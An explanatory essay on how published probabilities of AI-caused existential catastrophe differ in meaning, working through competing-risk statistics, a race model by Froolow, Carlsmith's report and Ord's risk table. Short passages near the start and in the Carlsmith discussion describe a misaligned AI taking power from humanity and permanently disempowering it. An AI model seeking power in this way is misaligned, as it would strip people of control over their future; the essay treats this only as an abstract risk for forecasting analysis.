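# Unconditional and conditional-on-survival probabilities in published AI risk estimates

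## Four probabilities that can describe the same danger

Researchers, forecasters and survey organisers publish estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. One person's estimate is informally called their p(doom), though people differ in what they count as doom. Many estimates give a separate figure for each pathway, meaning each route by which AI could lead to the catastrophe. A forecaster who publishes "misalignment 80%, misuse 10%" may agree completely with one who publishes "misalignment 80%, misuse 50%", although a reader will probably conclude that they disagree about misuse. At least four quantities are called "the probability of a misuse catastrophe", and the same beliefs can give a different number for each.

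### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is when people deliberately use AI to cause harm or seize power, and the AI does what they ask. Misalignment is when AI pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates the two by whether primary responsibility lies with the humans using the AI as a tool or with the AI system itself. It adds a third category, systemic risk, for unintended harm that emerges from AI's place in larger social systems, and acknowledges that many real risks combine several causes or cannot be classified at all. The calculations below only require assigning each catastrophe to one category, so a third category would make them longer but not otherwise change them.

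Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, describe both pathways at their most extreme. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities. An AGI with goals its designers did not intend has a reason to take power from humanity, because power and resources help with almost any goal. If the AGI instead shares its operators' goals, it gives them more power than any earlier technology has given anyone, and they could use it to subjugate everyone else. Such a misuse catastrophe seems to require an AGI aligned well enough for its operators to direct it, so the two dangers are connected, which matters for one of the conversions below.

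### Why an existential catastrophe can happen only once

The catastrophe here is existential, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares the definitions in use. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition covers premature extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Besides extinction, Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* lists collapse without recovery and dystopia without escape.

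Such an event can happen at most once because it is permanent. A species cannot die out twice, and a civilisation cannot permanently lose its future twice.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and note that these can overlap. For example, humanity might lose control to a misaligned AI and die out a century later. To count this as one catastrophe, forecasters have to date it to the first permanent loss and treat the extinction as part of the aftermath. Ord dates slow disasters this way too. Convergence Analysis reports that Ord's estimate for climate change concerns the point of no return, not the final damage.

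The other complication is that some definitions of existential catastrophe do not require permanence. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of being overthrown, and argues that its arrival should still count as an existential catastrophe. If it were overthrown, another catastrophe could follow, so it would be only approximately true that an existential catastrophe can happen only once. The arithmetic here treats the loss as strictly permanent, as Bostrom's definition requires and as Ord, according to Greaves, also intends.

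Statisticians call risks "competing" when whichever occurs first prevents the others. Columbia Public Health's *Competing Risk Analysis* gives the example of older cancer patients, who could die of breast cancer, a heart attack or a traffic accident, but of only one of these. Medical researchers can count such deaths, but a danger that can occur only once leaves no such record to work from and, as Tom Chivers observes in a review of Ord's book *The Precipice*, no chance to learn by trial and error. A probability of existential catastrophe is therefore a degree of belief, and its meaning depends on the exact question that the person giving it had in mind.

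### The four quantities in one example

Suppose that the risk from misalignment comes first and causes a catastrophe with probability a = 80%. If humanity survives that risk, misuse causes a catastrophe with probability m = 50%. These numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not forecasts. Out of 100 equally likely futures, 80 end in a misalignment catastrophe. Of the remaining 20, 10 end in a misuse catastrophe and 10 avoid both.

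**First-event probability** is the unconditional chance that a pathway causes the catastrophe, having got there before any other. For misalignment it is a, or 80%. For misuse it is

(1 − a) × m = 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%.

First-event probabilities add up to the total risk T, here 90%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) builds its total in the same way:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, and p₂ is the probability that it then takes over. After a takeover, doom can happen in two ways, with probabilities p₃ and p₄. The factor (1 − p₃) is included because the second can happen only if the first has not.

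**Conditional-on-survival probability** is the chance that a pathway causes catastrophe, given that earlier pathways did not. For misuse it is m, or 50%, because misuse causes catastrophe in 10 of the 20 futures where misalignment did not. No pathway comes before misalignment, so its figure is still 80%.

**Share given catastrophe** is the probability that a pathway caused the catastrophe, given that one happened. It equals the pathway's first-event probability divided by T. Misalignment accounts for 80 of the 90 catastrophes, or 89%, and misuse for the other 10, or 11%. Shares add up to 100% whether the total risk is large or tiny.

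**Stand-alone probability** is the chance that a pathway would cause catastrophe in a world without the other pathways. If the pathways are independent, meaning that knowing whether one would cause catastrophe doesn't change the probability that the other would, the stand-alone figures are 80% for misalignment and 50% for misuse. They sum to 130% because in 40 of the 100 futures (0.8 × 0.5) each pathway would cause catastrophe without the other, and the sum counts those futures twice. Subtracting the 40 gives the total risk of 90%.

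| Quantity | Formula for misuse | Misalignment | Misuse | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-event probability | (1 − a)m | 80% | 10% | 90%, the total risk |
| Conditional-on-survival probability | m | 80% | 50% | 130%, which measures nothing |
| Share given catastrophe | (1 − a)m ÷ T | 89% | 11% | 100%, always |
| Stand-alone probability, if independent | m | 80% | 50% | 130%, with overlaps counted twice |

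The figures for misuse run from 10% to 50% and all come from one set of beliefs. Misalignment barely moves, because it goes first.

### Converting one quantity into another

The simplest way to convert one of these quantities into another is through the first-event probability. F₁ is the first-event probability of misalignment and F₂ is that of misuse, with misalignment still the earlier danger.

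| Misuse figure | From first-event probability | Back to first-event probability | Extra information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional on survival, m | m = F₂ ÷ (1 − F₁) | F₂ = (1 − F₁)m | The order of the dangers, and F for every earlier one |
| Share given catastrophe, s₂ | s₂ = F₂ ÷ T | F₂ = s₂T | The total risk, T |
| Stand-alone, n₂ | n₂ = F₂ + F₁q | F₂ = n₂ − F₁q | q, the chance that misuse would have struck in the futures that misalignment ended |

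**Conditional on survival.** These figures depend on the order of the dangers. Suppose the first-event figures are still 80% for misalignment and 10% for misuse, but the risk from misuse comes before the risk from misalignment. The conditional figure for misuse is then only 10%, while the figure for misalignment rises to 80 ÷ 90, or 89%. With three or more dangers, the first-event probability of each is its conditional figure multiplied by the chance of surviving everything before it. Dangers that run at the same time, with no fixed order, need a more detailed calculation.

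This multiplication does not require the factors to be independent, but each factor must take the earlier outcomes into account. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, examines a model in which humanity is destroyed if four layers of protection all fail: a technical plateau, a ban on research, alignment, and human oversight. An analyst with no evidence either way might give each layer a 50% chance of failing after the ones before it have failed, which makes destruction 6.25% likely. Grossi objects that some methods of oversight would themselves rely on aligned AI. Losing those methods when alignment fails raises the chance that oversight fails to 75%, and destruction becomes about 9.4% likely. The first calculation used an estimate for oversight in general where it needed the chance that oversight fails once alignment has failed. An estimate for misuse in general can be wrong in the same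 way when the formula requires the probability of misuse given survival.

The **share given catastrophe** is the fraction of catastrophes that a danger would account for. It carries no information about how likely a catastrophe is, so the total risk has to be given separately. Suppose misalignment comes first and has a share of 89%, and misuse has the other 11%. If the total risk is 10%, the first-event probabilities are 8.9% and 1.1%, and the probability of a misuse catastrophe given that people survive misalignment is 1.2%. That conditional probability rises to 50% if the total risk is 90%, and to 92% if it is 99%. Someone who reports only the 11% share could hold any of these views.

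The **stand-alone** probability is the hardest to convert to, because it depends on futures that never take place. Misalignment ends 80 of the 100 futures before misuse could end them. Let q be the share of those 80 that misuse would otherwise have ended. If q is 0, the stand-alone probability of misuse equals its first-event probability, 10%. If q is 100%, it is 90%. Independence means that q equals m, which is the only case in which the stand-alone probability is 50%.

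Assuming independence simplifies the calculation, especially with many dangers. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) assumes N statistically independent threats, so the chance of surviving them all is the product of the separate survival chances. In the example, that is 20% × 50% = 10%, the 10 futures that escape. Before bringing in any further evidence, the paper assumes nothing about how deadly each threat is, which amounts to a survival chance of one half per threat. Ten threats then leave less than one chance in a thousand of surviving them all.

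Misuse and misalignment, though, are probably not independent, because misuse on this scale seems to need an AI that obeys its operators, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out. The value of q therefore depends on how one imagines misalignment disappearing. If engineers solve the alignment problem, the 80 futures contain extremely powerful AI under somebody's control, and misuse might be more likely there than among the original survivors, some of which may have survived because nobody ever built such a system. If nobody builds it in the 80 futures either, there is nothing to misuse and q falls towards zero. A stand-alone probability is incomplete unless its author says which of these cases it assumes.

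### Two meanings of "unconditional"

First-event and stand-alone probabilities can both fairly be called "unconditional", since neither contains a "given that". But in the example, the first-event probability of misuse is 10% and the stand-alone probability is 50%. The first-event figure applies to the actual world, where a misalignment event could come first, and the stand-alone figure applies to an imaginary world without misalignment.

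Medical statisticians met this problem long ago and use separate terms for the different probabilities. Paul Dickman's *Competing risks*, a tutorial on cancer survival, uses "crude probability" for the probability of dying of cancer when other causes of death are also present. The "net probability" is what that probability would be if nobody died of anything else. Cronin and Feuer show that the crude probabilities for all causes of death add up to total mortality, but the net probabilities do not. They also show that if the causes are independent, the net hazard equals the crude hazard, where a hazard is the rate at which a cause kills the people still alive. Independence also makes the conditional and stand-alone figures for misuse agree at 50%.

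Statistical terms can also mislead. Andersen's *CompetingRisks as multi state model* gives "marginal" as another name for the crude probability, and "marginal" is the usual textbook word for a probability without conditions. Andersen stresses in the same passage that the crude probability depends on the hazards of every cause, because a person has to survive all of them until one strikes. Someone's estimate of the "unconditional" risk of misuse therefore changes when they change their mind about misalignment, even if their view of misuse stays the same.

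If an author gives a total risk, adding up the separate figures can help to tell the two meanings apart. Figures that add up to the total are consistent with first-event probabilities. If they add up to more than the total, they cannot all be first-event probabilities. The test is weak for small risks. Independent stand-alone risks of 3% and 2% give a total of 4.94%, which rounds to their sum, 5%. Risks of 80% and 50% give a total of 90% but add up to 130%, a gap of 40 percentage points.

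An estimate that isn't conditional on survival may still assume that transformative AI arrives, which means setting p₁ to 100% in the formula from *The Economics of p(doom)*. "Unconditional" is therefore only informative when the author says which condition is absent.

### An earlier danger can overshadow a later one

The same arithmetic applies to risks other than misuse and misalignment. Alexey Turchin, who writes on existential risk, gave a starker example in a forum comment on Rozendal's *Eight high-level uncertainties about global catastrophic and existential risk* (2019). Turchin supposes a 90% chance of a biological catastrophe before 2030 and, if that does not happen, a 90% chance of an AI catastrophe between 2030 and 2050. The total risk is 99%. Biology accounts for 90 percentage points and AI for only 9, because an AI catastrophe can happen only in the 10% of futures without a biological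 one. Turchin says that earlier risks "overshadow" later ones.

In this case, a table of first-event probabilities would make AI look a tenth as dangerous as biology, even though anyone alive in 2030 would face exactly the same risk from AI as people had faced from biology before. The 9% is the correct probability that AI ends humanity, but it understates how dangerous AI would be to the people still alive to face it.

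The size of the effect depends on how likely the earlier danger is. Rozendal calculates that a 10% chance of a climate catastrophe before 2050 lowers the risk from AI after 2050 by only a tenth, in reply to people who dismiss AI risk as futuristic because they think climate change will bring catastrophe sooner. A later risk of 50% would become 45%. Turchin's 90% biological risk would cut the same 50% to 5%.

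## How the probabilities divide when several dangers run at once

Misalignment and misuse could both be threats from the day powerful AI exists. If so, calculating their probabilities means accounting for which one causes a catastrophe first, using methods from the statistics of competing risks.

### Hazards and cumulative incidence

The basic quantity is the cause-specific hazard, h_k(t), the rate at which cause k strikes those still alive at time t:

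h_k(t) = P(cause k strikes between t and t + Δ, given survival to t) ÷ Δ, as Δ shrinks towards zero.

Andersen, Abildstrom and Rosthøj, in *Competing risks as a multi-state model*, derive everything else from these hazards. The chance of surviving all causes until time t depends on their sum:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ [h₁(u) + h₂(u) + …] du).

The cumulative incidence of cause k is the chance that it has struck by time t:

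F_k(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h_k(u) S(u) du.

For cause k to strike at moment u, a person must survive every cause until u, which has probability S(u). Cause k then strikes at rate h_k(u). The integral adds up these chances over all the moments before t, so cumulative incidence is the probability that cause k strikes before t and before any other cause.

Suppose misalignment has a constant hazard of 0.10 a year and misuse a constant hazard of 0.05. As before, the numbers are only for illustration. A hazard of 0.10 is a rate, so the chance of a strike within one year comes out slightly lower, at 9.5%, because the rate applies only to those still alive. The combined hazard is 0.15, so the chance of surviving ten years is exp(−1.5), or 22.3%, and the total risk is 77.7%. For misalignment the integral gives

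F₁(10) = (0.10 ÷ 0.15) × 77.7% = 51.8%.

The same formula gives 25.9% for misuse. With constant hazards, each danger's share of the catastrophes equals its share of the combined hazard, whatever the deadline. Here the shares are two thirds and one third.

If misuse did not exist and the misalignment hazard stayed the same, the probability that misalignment would cause a catastrophe within ten years would be 1 − exp(−1), or 63.2%. The corresponding probability for misuse alone is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39.3%. These add up to 102.6% because the sum again double-counts the overlap, which is 24.9% of futures if the dangers are independent.

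| Deadline | Total risk | Misalignment, first-event | Misuse, first-event | Misalignment, stand-alone | Misuse, stand-alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13.9% | 9.3% | 4.6% | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 10 years | 77.7% | 51.8% | 25.9% | 63.2% | 39.3% |
| 50 years | 99.9% | 66.6% | 33.3% | 99.3% | 91.8% |

Over one year, the unconditional and conditional-on-survival probabilities nearly agree. Over fifty years, misuse has a 33.3% chance of ending the world, but would have a 91.8% chance if it were the only danger.

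Dropping the fixed order also changes what "conditional on survival" can mean. At any given moment, the hazard is the conditional figure, since it applies to those who have survived so far. Over a ten-year period, the figure depends more on how the condition is worded. For example, the probability of a misuse catastrophe given that misalignment does not cause one in those ten years is 25.9 ÷ (100 − 51.8), or 53.7%. This is well above the stand-alone 39.3%, even though the dangers are independent, because the condition excludes the futures in which misalignment struck first but includes all those in which misuse struck first and so prevented a misalignment catastrophe. When misalignment always came first, both figures were 50%.

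Each danger's cumulative incidence also depends on the other hazards, through S(u). Koller, Raatz and colleagues illustrate this in *Competing risks and the clinical community* (2011) with an imaginary drug trial whose hazards have the same two-to-one ratio. One drug halves the hazard of the disease under study but doesn't affect the hazard of death from other causes, so more patients live long enough to die of those causes. Halving the misalignment hazard to 0.05 would likewise raise the ten-year probability for misuse from 25.9% to 31.6%, although total risk would fall to 63.2%.

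A second drug in the same trial cuts the disease hazard by 40% and the hazard of other deaths by 20%. Other causes still eventually kill more patients than they would under placebo. In the AI version, misuse would end 40% of futures in the long run instead of 33%. The first-event probability of misuse can therefore rise even when misuse has become less dangerous in every year.

### Why the usual survival estimate overstates a cause

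Researchers who want the probability of death from one cause often use the Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard way to estimate survival when some patients leave a study early. Each time a death occurs, it calculates the fraction of patients still under observation who survive, then multiplies these fractions together. A patient who moves abroad is "censored", which means the patient counts as under observation only until leaving. The method in effect assumes that patients who left go on dying at the same rate as those who stayed.

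Treating a patient as censored is reasonable if they have moved abroad, but makes no sense if they have died of something else. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* explains that the event of interest may still happen, unobserved, to a censored patient, but can never happen after a competing event such as death.

In the fixed-order example, an analyst who codes the 80 misalignment futures as censored divides the 10 misuse futures by the remaining 20 and reports a misuse risk of 50%, when the true incidence is 10%. With the constant hazards above, the same procedure gives a misalignment risk of 63.2%, when the true incidence is 51.8%.

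Andersen and colleagues show that one minus the Kaplan–Meier estimate is never below the estimated cumulative incidence, and that the two are close only when the other hazards are small. *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data* (2016) describes such estimates of incidence as biased upward whether or not the competing events are independent. If the events are independent, 63.2% is a correct stand-alone probability, but it still overstates the probability that misalignment will actually end the world.

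The gap can be large in hospital data. In *Lessons learned*, the estimated chance that a hospital patient dies within 30 days is 0.24 when discharge is treated as a competing event and 0.37 when it is ignored. *Estimating risk of encapsulating peritoneal sclerosis* examines a rare complication of peritoneal dialysis, whose patients often die of something else first. Earlier studies ignored those deaths, which probably created the impression that the risk rises exponentially with years of treatment. The pattern disappeared once the analysis accounted for death. The overestimate grows with longer follow-up and more frequent competing events, as the fifty-year row of the table suggests.

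The mistake is common among specialists. Koller and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of patients prone to competing risks, all from leading clinical journals, and found problems with competing risks in 35. Of those, 24 had used Kaplan–Meier estimates in this way.

Censoring the competing events is nevertheless a sound way to estimate a hazard, as Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher (2025) explain in *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data*. To find the hazard of misuse in year six, an analyst needs to know how many futures are still running at that point and how many of them misuse ends soon after. It doesn't matter why the others are gone. The analyst makes an error later, when converting that hazard into a probability and leaving the other hazards out of S(u). Beyersmann and colleagues add that this kind of censoring does not show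 what would happen in a world without the competing event.

### What first events cannot reveal

Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* that no amount of data on first events alone can settle that "what if" question.

Tsiatis gives each individual a potential survival time for each cause. Y₁ is the age at which the individual would die if cause 1 were the only cause, Y₂ is the same for cause 2, and so on. The stand-alone risk of cause 1 depends only on Y₁, but only the smallest of these times actually occurs, so researchers observe only that time and its cause. Tsiatis shows that even if a researcher knew the first-event probabilities perfectly for every cause and age, a set of independent potential survival times could always reproduce them exactly. The good fit of a model with independent causes is therefore no evidence that the causes are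 independent. Models with dependent causes can fit the same data and have different stand-alone risks.

A numerical example in the paper shows how far wrong the assumption can lead. The joint survival function is

P(Y₁ > t₁ and Y₂ > t₂) = exp(−λt₁ − μt₂ − δt₁t₂),

where δ links the two causes. Setting t₂ to zero removes the second cause, so the true stand-alone survival for the first is exp(−λt). An analyst who sees only first events will find a hazard of λ + δt for cause 1. If this analyst assumes independence, the calculated stand-alone survival is exp(−λt − δt²/2). With λ = 0.1, μ = 0.2 and δ = 0.02, the true stand-alone risk over ten years is 63.2%, and the analyst's calculation, done without a slip, gives 86.5%.

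A danger's stand-alone probability lies between its first-event probability and the total risk. Bedford and Meilijson credit these bounds to Peterson in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*. For misuse, the range was 10% to 90% in the fixed-order example, and it is 25.9% to 77.7% in the ten-year example. Assuming the dangers are independent gives 39.3% in the ten-year example, which is only one of the possible values.

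In medicine, as with misalignment, the effect of removing a competing cause depends on how it is removed. Koller and colleagues relay an example about a world without lung cancer deaths. If a new chemotherapy achieved this, other causes of death would continue as before. If everyone stopped smoking, deaths from heart disease and chronic lung disease would also fall, which would produce a different survival curve.

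Medical researchers may be able to get around Tsiatis's result by using data on how individuals differ, such as their age or treatment. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) sets out conditions under which such data identify the stand-alone risks in two common families of models. This method requires comparing many individuals, so it can't be applied to humanity as a whole, which is a single case.

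There are no first-event data for existential catastrophe, only opinions, but the theorem applies to a complete set of opinions just as it does to perfect data. Two forecasters could publish identical first-event probabilities for misuse and misalignment in every year until 2100. A reader could work out their hazards, their total risk and the share of each danger, but not what either forecaster thinks misuse would do in a world without misalignment. One might believe that the same reckless development produces both dangers, so that most futures lost to misalignment would otherwise have been lost to misuse, while the other might believe that the dangers are unrelated. No future event could settle their disagreement, since the first catastrophe prevents the second, so the only way to learn what each forecaster believes is to ask.

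### Putting AI risk into a race

Most numerical models of AI risk do not consider which of several dangers would happen first. The best known, in Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, multiplies the probabilities of six steps. The first is that advanced AI arrives by 2070, and the last two are that humanity is permanently disempowered and that this is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's estimate was roughly 5%, which he later raised to about 10%.

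Froolow, a modeller with a background in health economics, objected to this structure in *The Race to the End of Humanity*, an essay posted in May 2023 for the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest. Froolow compares Carlsmith's model to a hurdles race in which AI is the only runner and destroys humanity if it finishes. The product of the six probabilities is the chance that it clears every hurdle. In reality there are other runners, and AI destroys humanity only if it finishes first. An asteroid, a pandemic or a nuclear war might end humanity before AI does, or researchers might make AI safe before it causes a catastrophe. A chain of undated probabilities cannot represent these possibilities. Grossi also criticises "linear" models of this kind, but because one failure can make the next more likely, which would raise the estimate, whereas Froolow's objection would lower it.

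Froolow's model keeps Carlsmith's steps and attaches a length of time to each. It has three competitors:

- Out-of-control AI catastrophe, in which AI does something that no human wanted. This runner follows Carlsmith's steps, with the assumption that somebody invents AI before 2070.
- A good AI outcome, in which researchers solve alignment so completely that the risk of out-of-control AI drops to zero.
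- An unrelated catastrophe, which covers a permanent totalitarian takeover at any time from now, human extinction from a non-AI cause at any time after the invention of AI, and deliberate misuse of AI.

Misuse does not fit neatly in the third group because the model gives it no timing of its own. If AI causes a catastrophe, the model tests once for misuse, which splits AI catastrophes between misuse and misalignment in a fixed proportion, regardless of which would have happened first.

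The probabilities and dates come mainly from a survey that Froolow ran in 2022 among people interested in AI risk. Bates reports in the companion essay, *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, that 42 people answered, of whom 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert. *The Race to the End of Humanity* takes from the survey a 17.8% chance of an AI catastrophe if AI is invented, of which 9.7 percentage points are out-of-control AI and the remaining 8 or so are misuse. The median respondent expected a catastrophe, if one came, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution to alignment in 2060. Froolow took the extinction risks from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and the risk of totalitarianism from a 2008 estimate by the economist Bryan Caplan.

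The starting level is uncertain. In Bates's essay, the average answers for the separate steps multiply to 18.7% for out-of-control AI alone, and respondents who gave that probability directly averaged 23.2%. Both are about twice the figure in the race. Comparing the two model structures is more informative than either result, because both structures use the same inputs.

To simulate the race, Froolow holds each step's probability at its average, so any change in the result comes from the timing. The model draws the times at random from the survey answers in each of thousands of runs and records which outcome comes first. Out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe in 9.8% of runs when timing is left out and 6.7% when it is included, a fall of about a third.

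A median date would hide this effect, since the median respondent expected catastrophe a few years before alignment. But about a fifth of the answers put alignment before catastrophe, and a few more put the two at almost the same time. The time available also matters. Moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk of an out-of-control catastrophe, because researchers have longer to solve alignment. If catastrophe comes quickly, there is little time for anything else to happen first, and timing makes much less difference.

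### Safer, or merely overtaken

The AI figure could fall from 9.8% to 6.7% because alignment is solved first, in which case humanity escapes the danger. A pandemic or a dictatorship that came first would lower the figure by just as much but leave humanity no better off.

Froolow does not report a run with either competitor removed, but the inputs allow a rough check. Misuse explains none of the fall, because it has no timing in the model. For non-AI catastrophes to explain all of it, they would have to come first in 32% of the futures that out-of-control AI would otherwise have ended. The median date of catastrophe is about thirty years away, so this would require a hazard of 1.3% a year, or a 72% chance of a non-AI catastrophe per century. Ord puts the total existential risk over the next hundred years, including AI, at one in six. Spread evenly, even this total is only 5% over thirty years,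 which would lower 9.8% to 9.3%. Caplan's figure, which Froolow considers very low, would not add much.

By this estimate, other catastrophes account for about half a point of the 3.1-point fall, and alignment accounts for the remaining 2.6. That would require alignment to be achieved in time in somewhat more than a quarter of the relevant futures, which is plausible given the survey's dates. The split is approximate because some respondents gave much later dates, and in those runs there is more time for other catastrophes to occur.

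Froolow gives the other catastrophes more weight, writing that "nearly half" of the probability moved to AI's competitors and that quite a lot of it went to outcomes such as nuclear war and totalitarian rule. "Nearly half" doesn't match a fall of a third. The number of runs that end in nuclear war is also a poor guide to how many AI catastrophes it displaced. In about 90% of futures, out-of-control AI would not have caused a catastrophe anyway, so a war in one of them doesn't lower the AI figure.

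Froolow does not claim that the model is better than Carlsmith's in general. Froolow's model treats alignment as a single breakthrough, though progress may come in stages. It assumes that time limits alignment research, though the limit might be money or expertise. It also leaves out how governments would react. Carlsmith's simpler chain makes no assumptions about any of these. In an exploratory version of Froolow's model, researchers can also prevent disaster by inventing a reliable test for misaligned AI. This lowers the risk considerably further, but Froolow keeps the result out of the main findings.

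The survey's wording causes a more basic problem. Bates acknowledges that it never told respondents how to treat other existential risks. Some assumed that no other catastrophe would happen first, and others allowed for the possibility. The simulation correctly adjusts the first group's figures for competing risks, but the second group had already lowered theirs to account for other catastrophes, so the simulation lowers them a second time. Bates thinks the answers are slightly too high on average and that good structural modelling can work around the problem, but a modeller would need to know which respondents made which assumption.

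## What Toby Ord's table of existential risks reports

It is also unclear how the figures in the best-known table of existential risks, Table 6.1 of Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), account for other catastrophes. Each row gives the chance that one danger causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. "Anthropogenic" risks are those that humans create.

| Danger | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
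|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| **Total natural risk** | **1 in 10,000** | **0.01%** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
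| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| **Total anthropogenic risk** | **1 in 6** | **16.7%** |
| **Total existential risk** | **1 in 6** | **16.7%** |

### Personal estimates that allow for a response

Ord discussed the table in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, *#72*, 2020). The book gives scientific figures where they exist, such as astronomers' estimate of about a 1 in 1.5 million chance that an asteroid more than ten kilometres across will hit Earth in an average century. Ord "cordoned off" his personal judgements in the table, because even for asteroids nobody knows how likely humanity would be to survive the impact.

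The table's estimates for natural risks have more evidence behind them than those for engineered pandemics or advanced AI, because Ord can use humanity's survival record only for natural risks. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If the natural extinction risk were 1% a century, the chance of lasting that long would be only about two in a billion. The natural risk must therefore be far lower, including the risk from natural dangers that nobody has discovered yet.

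The estimates also allow for humanity's efforts to protect itself. Ord calls them "my actual best guesses of the chance the threats materialise" and expects people to take the dangers more seriously as they grow. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the total would be about 1 in 3 if the world carried on mostly ignoring the dangers. Ord preferred not to use that figure as the main estimate because "business as usual" is hard to define. It could mean, for example, that safety spending stays at today's level or that it keeps growing at today's rate.

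Nor does the AI figure assume that anyone builds advanced AI. In the interview Ord gives a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and an 80% chance that humanity then stays in charge of its future:

50% × (1 − 80%) = 10%.

Forecasters who take the arrival of such AI for granted should compare their own figures with Ord's 20%, not the 10% in the table.

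Ord warns in the caption that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", or about 3% to 30% for AI. Michael Aird, a researcher then working with Convergence Analysis, found even that range surprisingly narrow. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), he argued that for risks like these it may be reasonable to be unsure even of the order of magnitude. The AI estimate could be a hundred times too high, though not a hundred times too low, since that would make the probability 1,000%.

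A reader replied to Aird that the factor of 3 may come from rounding. On a logarithmic scale, the halfway point between two neighbouring powers of ten is √10, or about 3.2, times the lower one. An estimate rounded to the nearest power of ten can therefore differ from the unrounded value by up to a factor of about 3 in either direction.

### Whether the rows allow for earlier catastrophes

Suppose climate change passes its point of no return in 2080 and a misaligned AI takes over in 2090. Ord dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, so he would attribute this one to climate change. That doesn't determine how he accounts for such a future in his AI estimate.

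If another existential catastrophe happened before AI would have caused one, a first-event probability would count that future as one without an AI catastrophe, a conditional-on-survival probability would exclude it, and a stand-alone probability would count it as an AI catastrophe.

Ord's wording gives some support to the first-event reading, because a threat can hardly "materialise" as an existential catastrophe in a future that is already lost. On whether to assume business as usual, Ord also told Wiblin and colleagues that a best guess of the chance that something happens is "just what a probability normally means", but Ord was not addressing which catastrophe would come first. The calculation of the 10% has no separate factor for surviving everything else until advanced AI arrives. The 50% might already include it, since a collapsed civilisation will not build such a system, but Ord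 does not say so explicitly.

The caption, however, suggests that the rows are stand-alone probabilities, which can overlap. Ord writes there that the numbers do not quite add up, partly because exact addition would give a false impression of precision and partly for reasons he covers in the chapter's discussion of combining risks. The second reason makes more sense if the rows overlap, because first-event probabilities add up exactly before rounding. The caption does not mention a survival condition, but Ord may have had one in mind.

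Aird's *Database of existential risk estimates*, a public spreadsheet launched in April 2020, includes Ord's figures. Aird has said that its main sheet holds unconditional estimates, meaning people's probabilities that things will actually occur, and that conditional estimates have a separate sheet. Aird was answering a reader who had asked whether the figures assumed that humanity would take every possible preventive measure, and competing catastrophes did not come up. The label "unconditional" therefore doesn't establish that Ord's figures follow the first-event reading, although it sounds as if they do. The classification is also Aird's, not Ord's, and the post that launched the database lists the difficulty of telling what people are estimating among the reasons to be sceptical of such figures.

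### What the total can reveal

Comparing the sum of the rows with the stated total might show which reading is correct. In the interview, Wiblin and colleagues describe the 1 in 6 as the sum of the rows, but the rows add up to 19.0%, or 1 in 5.3, if you count each danger once and leave out the subtotals.

If the dangers are independent, the chance of escaping them all is

0.9 × (29/30)² × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999² = 82.2%.

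Multiplying the chances of surviving each risk involves factors for AI, the two rows at 1 in 30, the row at 1 in 50, the three at 1 in 1,000 and the two at 1 in 10,000. The asteroid and stellar rows are too small to affect the result. Subtracting the product from 1 gives a total risk of 17.8%, or 1 in 5.6. If the rows are conditional on survival, the total is the same whatever order the dangers come in.

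The sum rounds to 1 in 5 and the product to 1 in 6, so the product seems to match Ord's total better, but a small amount of rounding in his estimates could explain the difference. If Ord's unrounded estimate for AI were 1 in 11, the rows would add up to 18.1%, which also rounds to 1 in 6.

Ord rounded much more coarsely than that. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he says the estimates are "usually" rounded to the nearest factor of 10. The table also has two rows at 1 in 30, which is about halfway between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 on a logarithmic scale. If the permitted values were 1 in 3, 1 in 10, 1 in 30 and so on, an entry of 1 in 10 could represent anything from about 6% to 18%. That range of 12 percentage points for one row is about ten times the 1.2-point difference between the two candidate totals.

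Correlation between the risks could also explain why the stated total of 16.7% is lower than both the sum of the rows (19.0%) and the total if the risks are independent (17.8%). Chapter 6 explains that the total depends on how far the risks overlap. It could range from 10%, the size of the largest row, if every other danger would strike only in futures where AI would strike too, to 19.0% if no two dangers would ever strike in the same future. A modest positive correlation would lower the total from 17.8% to 16.7%.

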